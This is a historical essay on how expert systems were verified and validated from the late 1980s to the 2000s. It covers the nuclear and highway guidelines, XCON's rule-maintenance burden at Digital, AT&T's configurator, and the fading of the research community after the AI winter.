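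The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose that a program must choose the right remedy for damaged road surfaces at least 90 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. The developer first runs a small pilot test, in which the program scores, say, 93 percent. The full test must then be large enough to distinguish 93 percent from 90, which means a standard error of at most 0.03 / 1.96 = 0.0153. (The handbook misprints this as 0.153.) The number of cases needed is

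N = 0.93 × 0.07 / 0.0153² ≈ 278.

If the pilot score had been 91 percent, the same formula would have required about 3,150 cases. MYCIN's evaluators had used ten.

### Workshops, journals and books

By the late 1980s, researchers in expert-system verification and validation were meeting regularly. The conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted workshops on verification, validation and testing from 1988, with one in Seattle as late as 1994. Others were held alongside IJCAI and ECAI, the main international and European AI conferences, and a separate European series, EUROVAV, began in 1991. O'Keefe and O'Leary's survey grew out of tutorials they gave at IJCAI in 1989 and at two later conferences on applications of AI.

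One 1990 issue of the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* contained at least six papers on verifying and validating expert systems, including a report on Lockheed's EVA and a study of how practitioners tested their systems. Wiley published an edited book on the subject in 1991. O'Keefe and O'Leary expected the work to continue, and wrote that in twenty years a developer would probably have an electronic workbench that checked the structure of the rules, managed the test cases and supplied the statistics.

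Many of the participants worked for government agencies and their contractors, and some later wrote official guidelines. At the 1989 AAAI workshop, for example, Lance Miller presented a method that fitted the US Department of Defense's reporting rules. He later helped write the guidelines for nuclear power.

### The nuclear guidelines

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American utilities, was studying expert systems for nuclear plants by the late 1980s. *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*, a 1990 conference paper, set out a plan to find which conventional software-testing methods would work on expert systems. The paper predicted that the knowledge base would need new methods. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software* (NUREG/CR-6316,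 1995). A contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), wrote its eight volumes for the commission and EPRI.

SAIC identified 153 techniques for checking conventional software. According to EPRI, these could be applied to every part of an expert system except the knowledge base. Between 21 and 50 techniques could find each type of defect in conventional software, so the difficulty for developers was choosing among them. For the knowledge base, a survey in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's third volume found four methods that had not appeared in the review of conventional testing. All four examined rules without running them.

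The guidelines grouped the methods into 16 packages. To find the right one, a developer answered three questions, which EPRI describes as follows.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How strict must the checking be? | Class 1 (strictest), Class 2 or Class 3, depending on the system's complexity and the integrity it needs |
| What stage has development reached? | Requirements, design or implementation |
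| Which part needs testing next? | The whole system, the knowledge base, the inference engine or another reusable part, or a conventional component |

Suppose a utility has written the rules for a program that will advise reactor operators in an emergency. Its engineers judge the program complex and its failure dangerous, so they put it in Class 1. With the rules written, development has reached implementation, and the engineers want to test the knowledge base first. They use these answers to look up a package in the manual, which lists the methods to use and their order. The package also explains what assurance each method gives, how far to take it, what qualifications the reviewers need and what results justify accepting or rejecting the system. For 11 of the methods, the manual adds a step-by-step procedure. Once the rules have passed, the engineers change their third answer from the knowledge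 base to "the whole system" and look up the package for that.

The final step was a demonstration on realistic and difficult situations, called validation scenarios. Mirsky, Hayes and Miller, who wrote the volume on these scenarios, found no standard for how many or what kind to use. They collected information on 39 validations of conventional nuclear software, sorted the scenarios into classes, and ranked the classes by how closely each represented a real plant.

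| Rank and class | What the tester compares the output with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plant | Measurements from a working nuclear plant | Instruments fail or drift, and most data come from normal operation |
| 2. Test | Measurements from an experimental facility | The facility is usually smaller than a plant and differs from it in design |
| 3. Basics | Solutions derived from the laws of physics | Few real situations are simple enough |
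| 4. Code | Results from accepted software that does the same job | That software may itself contain errors |
| 5. Licensing | Accepted results for cases that regulators require or recommend | The cases are deliberately pessimistic, not realistic |

For a modified program, the tester first did regression testing, rerunning trusted cases from the previous version to check that the changes had not broken anything else. The ranking differed from industry practice, because licensing scenarios had been the most common class in the 39 validations. Mirsky and colleagues still required testers to include any licensing scenarios that applied.

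They tried their procedure on "System A", a program that helped operators of boiling-water reactors choose emergency procedures. Their procedure called for at least 12 to 20 scenarios. They found six suitable plant events, including a loss of outside power at Vermont Yankee in 1991 and a partial failure to shut down the reactor at Browns Ferry. They judged none of the test, basics or code scenarios appropriate and took the rest from licensing documents. An experienced nuclear engineer had to make the final selection.

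Scenarios chosen for their difficulty are not a random sample of the situations the program will meet, so they cannot support a claim such as "right 90 percent of the time". Mirsky and colleagues did not intend them to, and described them as demonstrations that followed more thorough testing. Their standard for passing was still loose. Testers were to accept a system if its results were in "reasonably close agreement" with the data, with no numerical definition of "reasonably close". O'Keefe and O'Leary had compared letting programmers validate their own systems to letting the fox guard the henhouse, but Mirsky and colleagues let developers choose the scenarios, on the grounds that someone else had done the earlier testing.

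The guidance was weakest for Class 1, the most critical software. Mirsky and colleagues placed the programs from all 39 earlier validations in Class 2, and they admitted having less confidence in their advice for Class 1. The procedure did not require a rule base. Testers compared a program's outputs with the evidence and ignored its internal workings, so they could have used the same scenarios to test a neural network.

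### The highway handbook

The Federal Highway Administration wanted expert systems to preserve the knowledge of senior engineers nearing retirement. Its handbook cites inadequate testing as a major reason the transportation community had been slow to accept expert systems. Its tables of past methods list the ONCOCIN checker, CHECK, EVA, KB-Reducer and COVER, so the rule-checking research had reached at least one group of practicing engineers by 1995.

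Much of the handbook explains how to divide a rule base into parts small enough for an engineer to prove that each is consistent. Such a proof could also reduce the number of tests. Suppose two loan applicants differ in age and income but satisfy exactly the same conditions in the rules. The program will follow the same path and give the same answer for both. If an engineer has proved that the program meets its specification for all such applicants, one test is enough, because only a fault in the computer or its system software could make another fail. Each group of such applicants still needs its own test, and a rule base with n independent yes-or-no conditions can have 2ⁿ groups.

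To see whether the procedures were practical, the agency applied them with pen and paper to PAMEX, a 327-rule program for managing road surface maintenance. The agency found programming errors that neither the program's developers nor its users had known about. The handbook does not give the number or severity of these errors.

### What developers did

*Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, by Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, describes how developers worked a few years before the guidelines appeared. The researchers, from IBM and NASA, surveyed people from sixty expert-system projects and interviewed some of them. Seventy people replied, nearly all developers. Most of the systems diagnosed faults, 73 percent were in aerospace, and 70 percent were in operation. The figures therefore come mainly from a field where one would expect careful testing.

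Fifty-two percent of the systems had no written requirements. Some developers associated requirements with the "waterfall" method, in which one stage must be finished and approved before the next begins, and a few thought that method would be disastrous for expert systems. Others built a prototype first, then wrote its requirements and tested it against them.

Developers put about 24 percent of their effort into verification and validation. Two-thirds compared the system's output with expected results, 59 percent had the expert check the knowledge base, and 44 percent reported structural testing, which means choosing cases that exercise every part of the program. But interviews showed that many had not measured which rules their tests used, and apparently none had tried to test how rules interacted. They would have missed the multi-rule faults that KB-Reducer and COVER could find.

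About 75 percent of respondents thought their system was less accurate than they had expected, and 62 percent thought it was less accurate than the expert. Yet of those who gave an opinion, 96 percent considered it at least as reliable as ordinary software. It was encouraging for developers of rule checkers that only seven respondents said their systems used certainty factors, because most checkers could not handle them.

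In *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, Gilstrap considered the missing requirements the main problem. Gilstrap worked for a contractor that had helped NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center develop a method for building expert systems as a series of prototypes. The method recommended written requirements but left them optional. Gilstrap argued that verification and validation were impossible by definition without written requirements, and Goddard planned to make them compulsory for highly critical projects.

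The anomaly checkers worked without requirements, so "impossible" is too strong for verification. It is closer to the truth for validation. A developer can always compare a system with an expert, but cannot say whether 93 percent agreement is good enough unless someone has decided what is required.

One reason requirements were scarce was that people used expert systems for problems they could not specify exactly. The Federal Highway Administration points this out, and adds that with a precise specification a conventional program might have served better. Gilstrap accepted part of this, and thought developers should write requirements only after prototypes had settled the main uncertainties.

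Kelley and colleagues also checked whether the space station's existing software testing requirements would work for expert systems. Of 50 distinct requirements, 27 applied equally to conventional software and expert systems, and developers could meet another seven with existing methods. The remaining 16 were difficult or impossible to meet. Nine of those 16 assumed either a waterfall process or detailed requirements. Another called for independent checking, which was hard to arrange when only the expert who had supplied the rules could judge them. Like SAIC, they concluded that most conventional practice carried over to expert systems, and they advised against separate standards for them.

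### Whether anyone used the guidelines

Under both guidelines, developers were supposed to start checking a system while they were still deciding what it should do. SAIC's own survey had found that developers almost always waited until the system was complete, and then usually relied on what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's third volume calls "ad hoc testing". Following the guidelines would have meant a large change in how they worked. But the surveys came before the guidelines, so they are not evidence that developers ignored them.

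The known uses of the guidelines are trials by the organizations that produced them. SAIC applied its scenario procedure to System A and to a second program, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used in its emergency centre. A version of System A was running at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan, but its developers had validated that version separately, in work published in 1990. The Federal Highway Administration had analysed PAMEX and planned to test its handbook on working systems in several states, then revise it after about a year. The copy that the agency later converted from web pages for preservation is still the August 1995 draft and includes the request for comments. It contains no results from the state trials, if the agency completed them, though a final edition may have appeared elsewhere.

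## XCON and the cost of keeping rules up to date

An expert system that gives correct advice at release will start giving wrong advice if the facts behind its rules change. For XCON, the program that configured Digital Equipment's computers, those facts changed constantly because the company kept bringing out new parts. Digital kept XCON in daily use through the 1980s, and it became the best-known example of how much work it takes to maintain a large rule base.

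### From 250 rules to 6,200

Digital let customers choose their own combinations of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete, add whatever was missing, and work out where every part went in the cabinets. Several attempts to write a conventional program for the job failed, and in December 1978 Digital turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. He called his program R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) records how it grew in the first two years.

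| Date | Rules | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Rules for special situations |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | Complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities, and knowledge that problem reports showed to be missing |
| 1987 | about 6,200 | Seven years of new products and corrections |

McDermott guessed that the prototype held half the knowledge it needed. It held about a third, because handling special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task.

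In late 1979, Digital tested the program on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts reviewed the results, spending about an hour on most orders, and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The experts were impressed, and people at Digital expected that the program would soon configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly. But between May and December 1980, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders.

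The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of parts, errors in the data typed in, and confusion by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in XCON, so the program was at fault in about 24 percent of orders (three-fifths of 40 percent). The rate in the validation test was similar, at 24 percent of orders if each of the 12 mistakes was in a different order. Correcting those 12 had evidently done little for new orders, which were also becoming more complex. McDermott attributed this to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

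Meanwhile, McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten the program in OPS5, a newer version of the rule language he had first used. The work took four person-months and reduced 750 rules to 500, although the new version could do more. The team eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, replacing groups of special rules with general ones and simplifying the program's strategies.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980), a technical report, described refining and extending a program like XCON as "quite easy". In 1981 McDermott still thought that new abilities had required virtually no change to existing rules. But he also warned that adding knowledge piece by piece was likely to make a rule base convoluted and hard for its maintainers to understand, and he expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

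Digital took over the program in January 1981 with a group of 12 people, five of whom maintained and developed the rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the rule base at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day. The number of edits may have been higher, since a maintainer could change the same rule more than once. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but the system was becoming steadily harder to change.

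### Why changing one rule could upset others

Any program that did XCON's job would have needed changes as Digital introduced new products. Each change to XCON was difficult because of how its rules controlled the order of work.

Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, gives an example of an XCON rule in plain English. The rule adds a suitable power supply to the order if the program is currently assigning a power supply, a certain type of module is in a known position in a cabinet, the cabinet has space for a power supply, none is available yet, and the voltage and frequency are known. The first condition describes the program's current task rather than the computer being configured, and the programmer included it to keep the rule from firing before the program reached that task. Many rules contained a condition of this kind. Of the 480 rules McDermott counted in his 1980 report,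 96 existed to start a subtask.

OPS5 had no better place for such instructions. On each cycle, the inference engine compared all the rules with the current data and fired one whose conditions were met. Configuring an order typically took 1,000 steps, each with three possible continuations on average. To choose among them, McDermott relied heavily on the special case strategy. If one rule matched all the data that another matched, plus something more, the engine fired the more specific rule.

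Suppose a maintainer adds a power-supply rule for a new kind of cabinet. It has all the conditions of the general rule plus one that matches a description of the cabinet, so the engine selects it whenever both apply, as the maintainer intended. A year later, a colleague corrects an unrelated mistake by adding a condition about cables to the general rule. Each rule now has a condition that the other lacks, so the special case strategy no longer decides between them. The engine uses other criteria and may fire the general rule first, which gives the new cabinet the wrong power supply even though nobody has changed the cabinet's rule.

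One edit could also take effect at several points in the same job. Neumann reproduces a stretch of about 200 cycles from a run of XCON, in which the program enters the task of assigning a power supply six times, from five different tasks. A maintainer who changed a rule for that task had to consider all six entries.

Neumann cites a recent analysis of XCON's code that found further causes in its history. Over the years, developers had used different tricks to make rules fire in the right order, so a maintainer could not learn one method and expect to find it everywhere. Some rules served more than one situation, and a maintainer changing one could not be sure what its author had meant it to do.

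Rule checkers such as CHECK and COVER would have been of little help with this, because they ignored firing order.

### How RIME restructured the rules

Digital's remedy was a new rule language, RIME, in which its programmers began to write XCON again. Neumann describes three changes.

The first was to assign every rule to a "problem space", a group of rules that served one subtask. In the old version, a rule belonged to a subtask only because one of its conditions mentioned the subtask.

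The second was to give each problem space an explicit method for getting through its work. Many subtasks could use the same one, which had four steps:

1. Propose: suggest possible actions for the current goal.
2. Eliminate: judge how suitable they are and discard the poor ones.
3. Apply: carry out an action.
4. Evaluate: review the goal, then either repeat the steps or leave the problem space.

For the power supply, rules in the first step would list the available models as candidates, and rules in the second would eliminate those with the wrong voltage. RIME supplied the rules that kept the steps in order. A maintainer adding a new model would have to decide which step a rule belonged to, but would no longer need to invent a condition to make the rule fire at the right moment.

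The third change was a set of templates that specified which kinds of rules developers could write, so that they would all solve the same problem in the same way.

These measures were meant to reduce the effort each change required, but they could not reduce the number of changes, which depended on how fast Digital's products changed. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much the new language might ease maintenance while the new version was still being written, so they could judge the design but not measure the hours it saved over years of use.

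Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, later called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They repeated the figure of 6,200 rules and the judgement that XCON performed satisfactorily, but offered no new measurements of it to support this stronger description. They attributed the difficulty to large rule bases seldom specifying what function each rule performs. In their experimental language, a rule named an operation, such as displaying a car's status. The developer wrote the ways of performing it separately and stated explicitly how the program should choose among them.

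### AT&T's configurator

The telephone company AT&T faced a similar problem with its switching and transmission equipment. For some products, the rate of change approached the 40 to 50 percent a year that Digital had reported for XCON. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that maintenance costs were the most serious drawback of XCON's rules. They built their configurator, PROSE, around C-Classic, a language in which developers described the equipment and the limits on how parts could be combined, and left the order of reasoning to the system.

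One of their examples is a shelf with seven slots, which hold interface packs for telephone lines and packs that monitor the signals. Two statements govern the number of interface packs:

- Interface packs = lines ÷ 28 − common packs (which supply power and connections).
- Interface packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs.

If a customer asks for 224 lines, one common pack and two monitoring packs, the first statement requires 224 ÷ 28 − 1 = 7 interface packs, while the second allows at most 7 − 2 = 5. C-Classic detects the contradiction, and PROSE shows the customer which features are incompatible so they can decide what to give up. The two statements conflict whichever one the system applies first, so a maintainer can change one without working out when it will be applied.

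C-Classic also checked for contradictions between descriptions when developers loaded the knowledge base, before it was used. Wright and colleagues compare this to a programming language that catches errors before a program runs. Developers could therefore do some of the checking that had required separate rule checkers in the tool they used every day. The designers had kept such checks fast enough to be practical by restricting the language, which could not state that something was not the case and had no true "or". KB-Reducer, which accepted both, could take days to check a rule base.

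Wright and colleagues also held inspections in which a product expert read the descriptions alongside the developers. The expert often cleared up misunderstandings about the product, so the inspections tested whether the knowledge was true as well as consistent.

When AT&T made sweeping changes to one of its products, the developers updated PROSE's knowledge base without changing the programs that searched it, and the pricing, engineering and customer-service parts of the system all received the change at once. This is good evidence that the design worked for AT&T, but not that it would have solved Digital's problem. Wright and colleagues were describing their own product, which they call moderately sized, and they give no figures for maintenance effort to compare with XCON's.

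Neumann, who studied four configuration systems including XCON, had also concluded that such systems needed an architecture very different from a conventional rule base. He and AT&T's developers both responded to XCON's difficulties with proposals for another way for people to write knowledge down, not for learning it from examples.

### Whether XCON failed

Middlesex University's notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, state that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. That range cannot cover the whole period, given the problem reports of 1980, but it suggests that years of corrections had worked. These results do not fit the claim that XCON failed, which people usually make with its maintenance in mind. *AI memories*, on the website Software Memories, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the technological reasons the expert-system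 industry as a whole failed.

The usual estimate of XCON's savings is $25 million a year. The Middlesex notes give this figure, and so does *Time* magazine's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, which adds that XCON configured almost every computer Digital sold. Neither explains how the figure was calculated or whether maintenance costs were subtracted, and both may have taken it from the same source.

Maintenance costs can be roughly estimated from the size of Digital's group, which had 12 people when XCON had 850 rules. If the group had grown in proportion to the rules, it would have had about 88 people by 1987. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, they would have cost $8.8 million, about a third of the estimated savings. The rewrite in RIME would have added to this cost, and each rule may need more work in a larger system. Even so, XCON could have been very expensive to maintain and still have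 saved Digital several times what it cost.

Digital's own specialists did not treat XCON as a failure. In 1989, Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* set out a decade of lessons from designing and building a core group of configuration systems, of which XCON was the first. Digital probably would not have built the others if it had given up on the approach.

XCON showed that new rules could disturb existing ones, contrary to the early hope that a rule base could grow indefinitely by addition. Programmers later called this kind of accumulating maintenance burden "technical debt," and machine learning engineers went on to apply the term to their own systems.

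### What became of other early systems

Few expert systems had a maintenance group like Digital's. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up commercial systems built in the early and mid-1980s. He traced an important subset of the applications in a 1987 catalogue by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

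Gill's analysis suggested that the short-lived systems had not generally failed to meet their technical or economic objectives. The most significant causes appeared to be managerial:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The move from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organization's priorities changed.

The second and third causes, however, are only partly managerial. Losing a developer does more damage when nobody else can tell what that developer's rules are for, and the analysis of XCON's code had found this difficulty. Digital could absorb such losses because a whole group worked on the rules, and new members became proficient in OPS5 in about three months. A company whose expert system depended on one or two people could within a week lose the ability to change it. Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, advised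 companies to decide, before building a system, who would be responsible for updating it, since updating was often a large and continuing job.

*The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) reports that legislators amended and repealed laws at unpredictable intervals, and that the difficulty of keeping legal expert systems up to date had limited their practical use.

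*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favourable count, having found published records of 440 expert systems in use. But companies are more likely to publish an account of a new system that works than to announce later that they have stopped using it. Gill's method was better suited to finding abandoned systems, because he started with a list made in 1987 and asked what had happened to each one. He did not identify replacement by machine learning as a main cause of abandonment.

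## The AI winter and the break-up of the research community

Speakers at a 1984 AAAI meeting introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn that inflated expectations would end in disappointment. The collapse came a few years later. Research on checking expert systems grew quickly between 1987 and 1992, even as most of the systems that Gill traced fell out of use, and dwindled only later in the 1990s.

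Knowledge of how to verify and validate expert systems may have been lost partly through stigma, since people may have avoided anything connected with expert systems or AI after the disappointments. It may also have been lost because the researchers who knew the methods moved to other subjects, and the people who built the next generation of AI had never learned them.

### Growth while the vendors struggled

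AAAI's workshops on verification and validation produced about 125 papers between 1988 and 1992. O'Leary (1994), in *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems*, describes "an explosion of activity" over the previous five to ten years. Companies had built large numbers of expert systems since the mid-1980s and needed to test them, and some newer systems were used for critical tasks in aerospace and medicine. DARPA, NASA and ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme for information technology, funded the research. One ESPRIT project, VALID, produced a kit of seven checking tools.

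Several companies that sold expert-system software had already gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, according to *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter. Companies that depended on Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research, suffered most because few customers wanted it.

| Kind of tool | Units sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Units sold in 1989 |
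|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |
| Lisp-based | 900 | 1,100 | 970 |

Sales rose in all three categories, but by less than forecast. Harmon did not believe that any single number was correct, but he was confident of the overall picture and concluded in early 1990 that the AI winter was over. He also thought that Lucid, the leading seller of Lisp, would clearly survive, but it went bankrupt in 1994.

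### The last meetings

By the mid-1990s, research meetings were small. Fifteen people attended a workshop on validation at the 1994 European AI conference. Preece, who chaired it, reported that no talk dealt directly with finding anomalies in rule bases, which had been the field's main technical theme. He considered the technology for finding them "reasonably mature". Speakers had turned to newer kinds of knowledge-based system and to formal specification languages, in which an engineer describes a system precisely and then refines the description into a program.

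AAAI was still hosting a workshop in 1997. AAAI's *Verification & Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997) lists ten papers, compared with an average of 25 a year at the first five workshops.

The European series, EUROVAV, met every two years from 1991, with an extra workshop in 1998. Its fifth symposium, in Oslo in June 1999, drew 30 participants from ten countries. *The 5th European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems* (Coenen, 1999) records general agreement to meet in Germany in 2001 and in Poland in 2003. *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2000) reports that plans for 2001 were under way. But *European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems (EUROVAV)*, the series' page in the dblp database of computer science publications, lists no proceedings after Oslo. The organizers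 may still have met in 2001 without publishing anything.

The Oslo delegates disagreed about how broad their subject should be. Frans Coenen, one of the two chairs, proposed widening it to all AI systems. His examples were intelligent agents, which are programs that act with some independence, and case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. They did not include neural networks or any other kind of machine learning. Most delegates supported him, but Rik Gerrits, who was developing a rule checker at a Dutch company, wanted a narrower meeting for "true" knowledge-based systems.

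The other chair, Anca Vermesan, worked for the Norwegian company Det Norske Veritas, which certifies ships. She saw certification as the most advanced use of the checking methods. But shipowners had wanted certification themselves, and she was not convinced that the owners of expert systems or any other software did.

The decline may partly reflect finished work, since solved problems attract few new papers. Preece thought researchers understood rule checking well by 1994, and Coenen presumed in the Oslo talk that many of the techniques had reached the mainstream. But Coenen was probably too optimistic about practice. Batarseh (2011), in *Incremental Lifecycle Validation Of Knowledge-based Systems Through Commonkads*, calls CommonKADS the de facto standard method for building knowledge-based systems and points out that none of its models defined verification, validation or testing. Researchers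 had turned to other topics before the people building expert systems routinely checked them.

### Where the researchers went

Preece, who had developed COVER, brought the methods to knowledge management, in which an organization records what its staff know so that others can use it. By 1999 knowledge management was so fashionable that Coenen joked no modern expert-systems conference would be complete without a session on it. Preece proposed looking for conflicts between different experts' statements. The organization might want to keep such a conflict, because it could reveal how the organization applied its knowledge in practice. Preece later worked on explainable AI, the study of methods for making a program's decisions understandable to people.

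Tim Menzies's paper for the 1994 workshop was about determining whether a model was consistent with a set of test cases. Ten years later he was writing about AI mainly as a software engineer. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) uses the example of Remote Agent, a program that controlled NASA's Deep Space One probe. Engineers had tested it for a year, but it froze soon after taking control because two of its processes blocked each other. The unlikely timing that caused this had never occurred in a test.

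Menzies and Pecheur recommended methods from software engineering for such systems, including model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that violates a stated property. They wrote that AI had moved on from simple rule-based systems, and referred readers who wanted the traditional view to earlier reviews and to an online bibliography that Preece kept. So Menzies still knew about the rule checkers but judged them less relevant to the systems he now cared about.

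Menzies and Pecheur adapted their ranking of verification methods from slides by John Rushby of SRI International, a Californian research institute. Rushby wrote a report for NASA in 1988 on assuring the quality of AI software. He stayed in his main field, formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. He later worked on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

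Avelino Gonzalez of the University of Central Florida continued to work on expert systems. With Gonzalez among them, Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, described a way to test a rule base and then repair it:

1. A program generates a nearly exhaustive set of test cases and reduces it to a manageable number.
2. The system and a panel of experts each solve the cases.
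3. The experts rate all the answers without knowing who gave them.
4. The researchers combine the ratings into scores for the whole system, for each conclusion and for each rule.
5. If the experts preferred another answer to the one a rule produced, the procedure rewrites the rule.

In the fourth step, a rating counts for more if the expert was certain of it and seems competent on that case. An expert's ratings count for less if he answers "I don't know" or gives his own answer a poor mark after seeing his colleagues' solutions. MYCIN's evaluators had also hidden the source of each answer, but their evaluation did not link results to particular rules. The new procedure did, but it took even more of the experts' time, and the time required had already made such tests rare.

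Feras Batarseh wrote his 2011 dissertation under Gonzalez, with Rainer Knauf on the committee. He proposed using the results of each round of testing to choose the next test cases, and tried the method on a small system that contained deliberately planted errors. Gonzalez had passed his knowledge of verification and validation on to Batarseh, which preserved it for another decade. Batarseh later co-wrote the 2021 survey of AI assurance that cites the expert-system literature.

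In *Validation Of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Batarseh and Gonzalez (2015) describe the subject as one of "decreasing importance in the last decade" and say that research on it has "reduced drastically". They give "persistent software challenges and failures" as one of the main reasons.

This explanation is puzzling because they also report that most researchers considered rigorous verification and validation the only way to eliminate such failures, so more failures should have meant more work for the field. It makes more sense if customers responded to the failures by giving up on expert systems, which would have left less to validate. They do not make this connection in their abstract, which mentions neither the AI winter nor machine learning.

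### Loss of name, funding and customers

"Stigma" refers to a field's loss of reputation, not its loss of funding or customers. In early 1990 Harmon predicted that by the end of the year almost everyone would say "knowledge-based systems" instead of "expert systems". By December his newsletter had changed its title from *Expert Systems Strategies* to *Intelligent Software Strategies*. Companies changed their names too. According to Software Memories, Artificial Intelligence Corporation merged with the tool vendor Aion, and the new company took the name Trinzic.

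These changes are weak evidence of stigma. Harmon said he objected to the term "expert systems" because it described a role that only a small minority of the programs had ever played, and merged companies often take a new name. Antoni Ligęza, an automation researcher from Cracow, gave more direct evidence at the Oslo symposium when he said that people trusted database technology but not expert systems. He proposed treating rules and data as tables of the same kind, so that engineers could analyse both with methods closer to those they already trusted.

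Not everyone shared the distrust. The British Computer Society's Specialist Group on Expert Systems, still using that name, co-sponsored the symposium. Five years later Menzies and Pecheur put "Artificial Intelligence" in their title and described the technology as routine, no longer "mistrusted by the mainstream".

Funding for verification and validation lasted well beyond the first vendor failures. ESPRIT funded Safe-KBS, a project on certifying expert systems for safety-critical uses, until 1998. Project members presented their results at the EUROVAV symposium in Oslo, as members of earlier European projects had done at previous symposia. If EUROVAV depended on such projects for speakers, the end of the Safe-KBS grant may have hurt it more than the vendors' collapse a decade earlier.

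The evidence is strongest for the loss of customers. At AAAI's 1990 convention, only two companies demonstrated products that let users question a computer in ordinary English, though many such vendors had come the year before. Two of the best-known expert-system companies, IntelliCorp and Inference, turned to general programming tools. A reader commenting on Software Memories recalled competing in the mid-1990s against expert systems that diagnosed faults in computer networks. The reader said that the best of them could process only a couple of changes a second, far too few for a real network, and that they gave absurd answers to problems slightly outside their rules. This is a competitor's recollection, but it describes customers who rejected a product because it did not work well enough, regardless of what its makers called it.

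### Testing stigma and turnover

The stigma of AI probably wasn't enough on its own to end research on checking expert systems, since other lines of AI research survived it. Harmon noted that researchers were very interested in neural networks in 1989, when these had few commercial applications. Ten years later, agents and case-based reasoning were still active enough that Coenen suggested broadening EUROVAV to include them. Research on checking expert systems had itself expanded while the vendors were failing.

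A stigma attached to expert systems, rather than to AI in general, fits these facts better. It could have discouraged students from entering the field, but confirming this would require the students' own accounts of why they chose other subjects, because a shortage of jobs or grants would explain the falling attendance equally well.

Turnover among researchers is a plausible explanation for the loss, given the dates and the size of the field. A few departures can end a workshop with fifteen participants. The researchers were also scattered across departments with no particular connection to machine learning. When O'Keefe and O'Leary wrote their survey, for example, one worked in decision sciences and the other in a business school. Preece, Menzies, Rushby and Gonzalez all kept using what they knew, but none of them applied it to machine learning in the 1990s.

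Similar methods survived in simulation modelling, a field that did not break up. Simulation researchers write programs that imitate a real system, such as a factory, and must show that the imitation is close enough to be useful. The field shared people and techniques with expert systems. Osman Balci, a simulation specialist, wrote an early article on validating expert systems with O'Keefe and Eric Smith, published in 1987. Batarseh's dissertation covers face validation, in which experts judge whether results look reasonable, along with predictive validation, Turing tests and sensitivity analysis. Simulation researchers use the same four names, and they continued to teach these techniques at their annual Winter Simulation Conference through the 1990s and 2000s.

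The techniques lasted where people kept building the kind of model they were meant for, so uselessness does not explain why they disappeared elsewhere. But simulation kept its researchers, reputation and customers, so the comparison cannot show which of the three mattered most. It also provides little evidence about the rule checkers, which had no close equivalent in simulation.

If turnover were the whole explanation, the methods should have spread wherever the two communities met, and they did meet. De Raedt (1997), a machine learning researcher, contributed to the EUROVAV proceedings. In Oslo, a group from Aberdeen presented programs that used examples to find and repair faulty rules, a task close to machine learning. Coenen, one of the organizers, later moved into data mining, which searches large collections of data for patterns, so he had an opportunity to take the methods with him.

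Validation researchers borrowed from machine learning rather than the reverse. Preece's account of the 1994 workshop lists machine learning among the fields that had supplied them with techniques for correcting rule bases. Speakers in Oslo suggested applying their checks to databases, but the published accounts of the two meetings mention no similar proposal for learned models. The departures left few people to argue for the older methods, and a machine learning researcher who had heard the arguments would still have needed a reason to think the methods applied to a model without written rules.

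## Meeting a specification versus predicting unseen cases

Machine learning researchers may have ignored the older methods because those methods checked for something the researchers did not need. A rule base is correct if it meets its specification, a statement, independent of the program, of what its outputs must or must never be, while a learned model succeeds if it generalizes to cases outside its training data. If these are different kinds of correctness, methods designed for one may have been no use for the other, and people could have dropped them for sound technical reasons.

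### Two definitions of correctness

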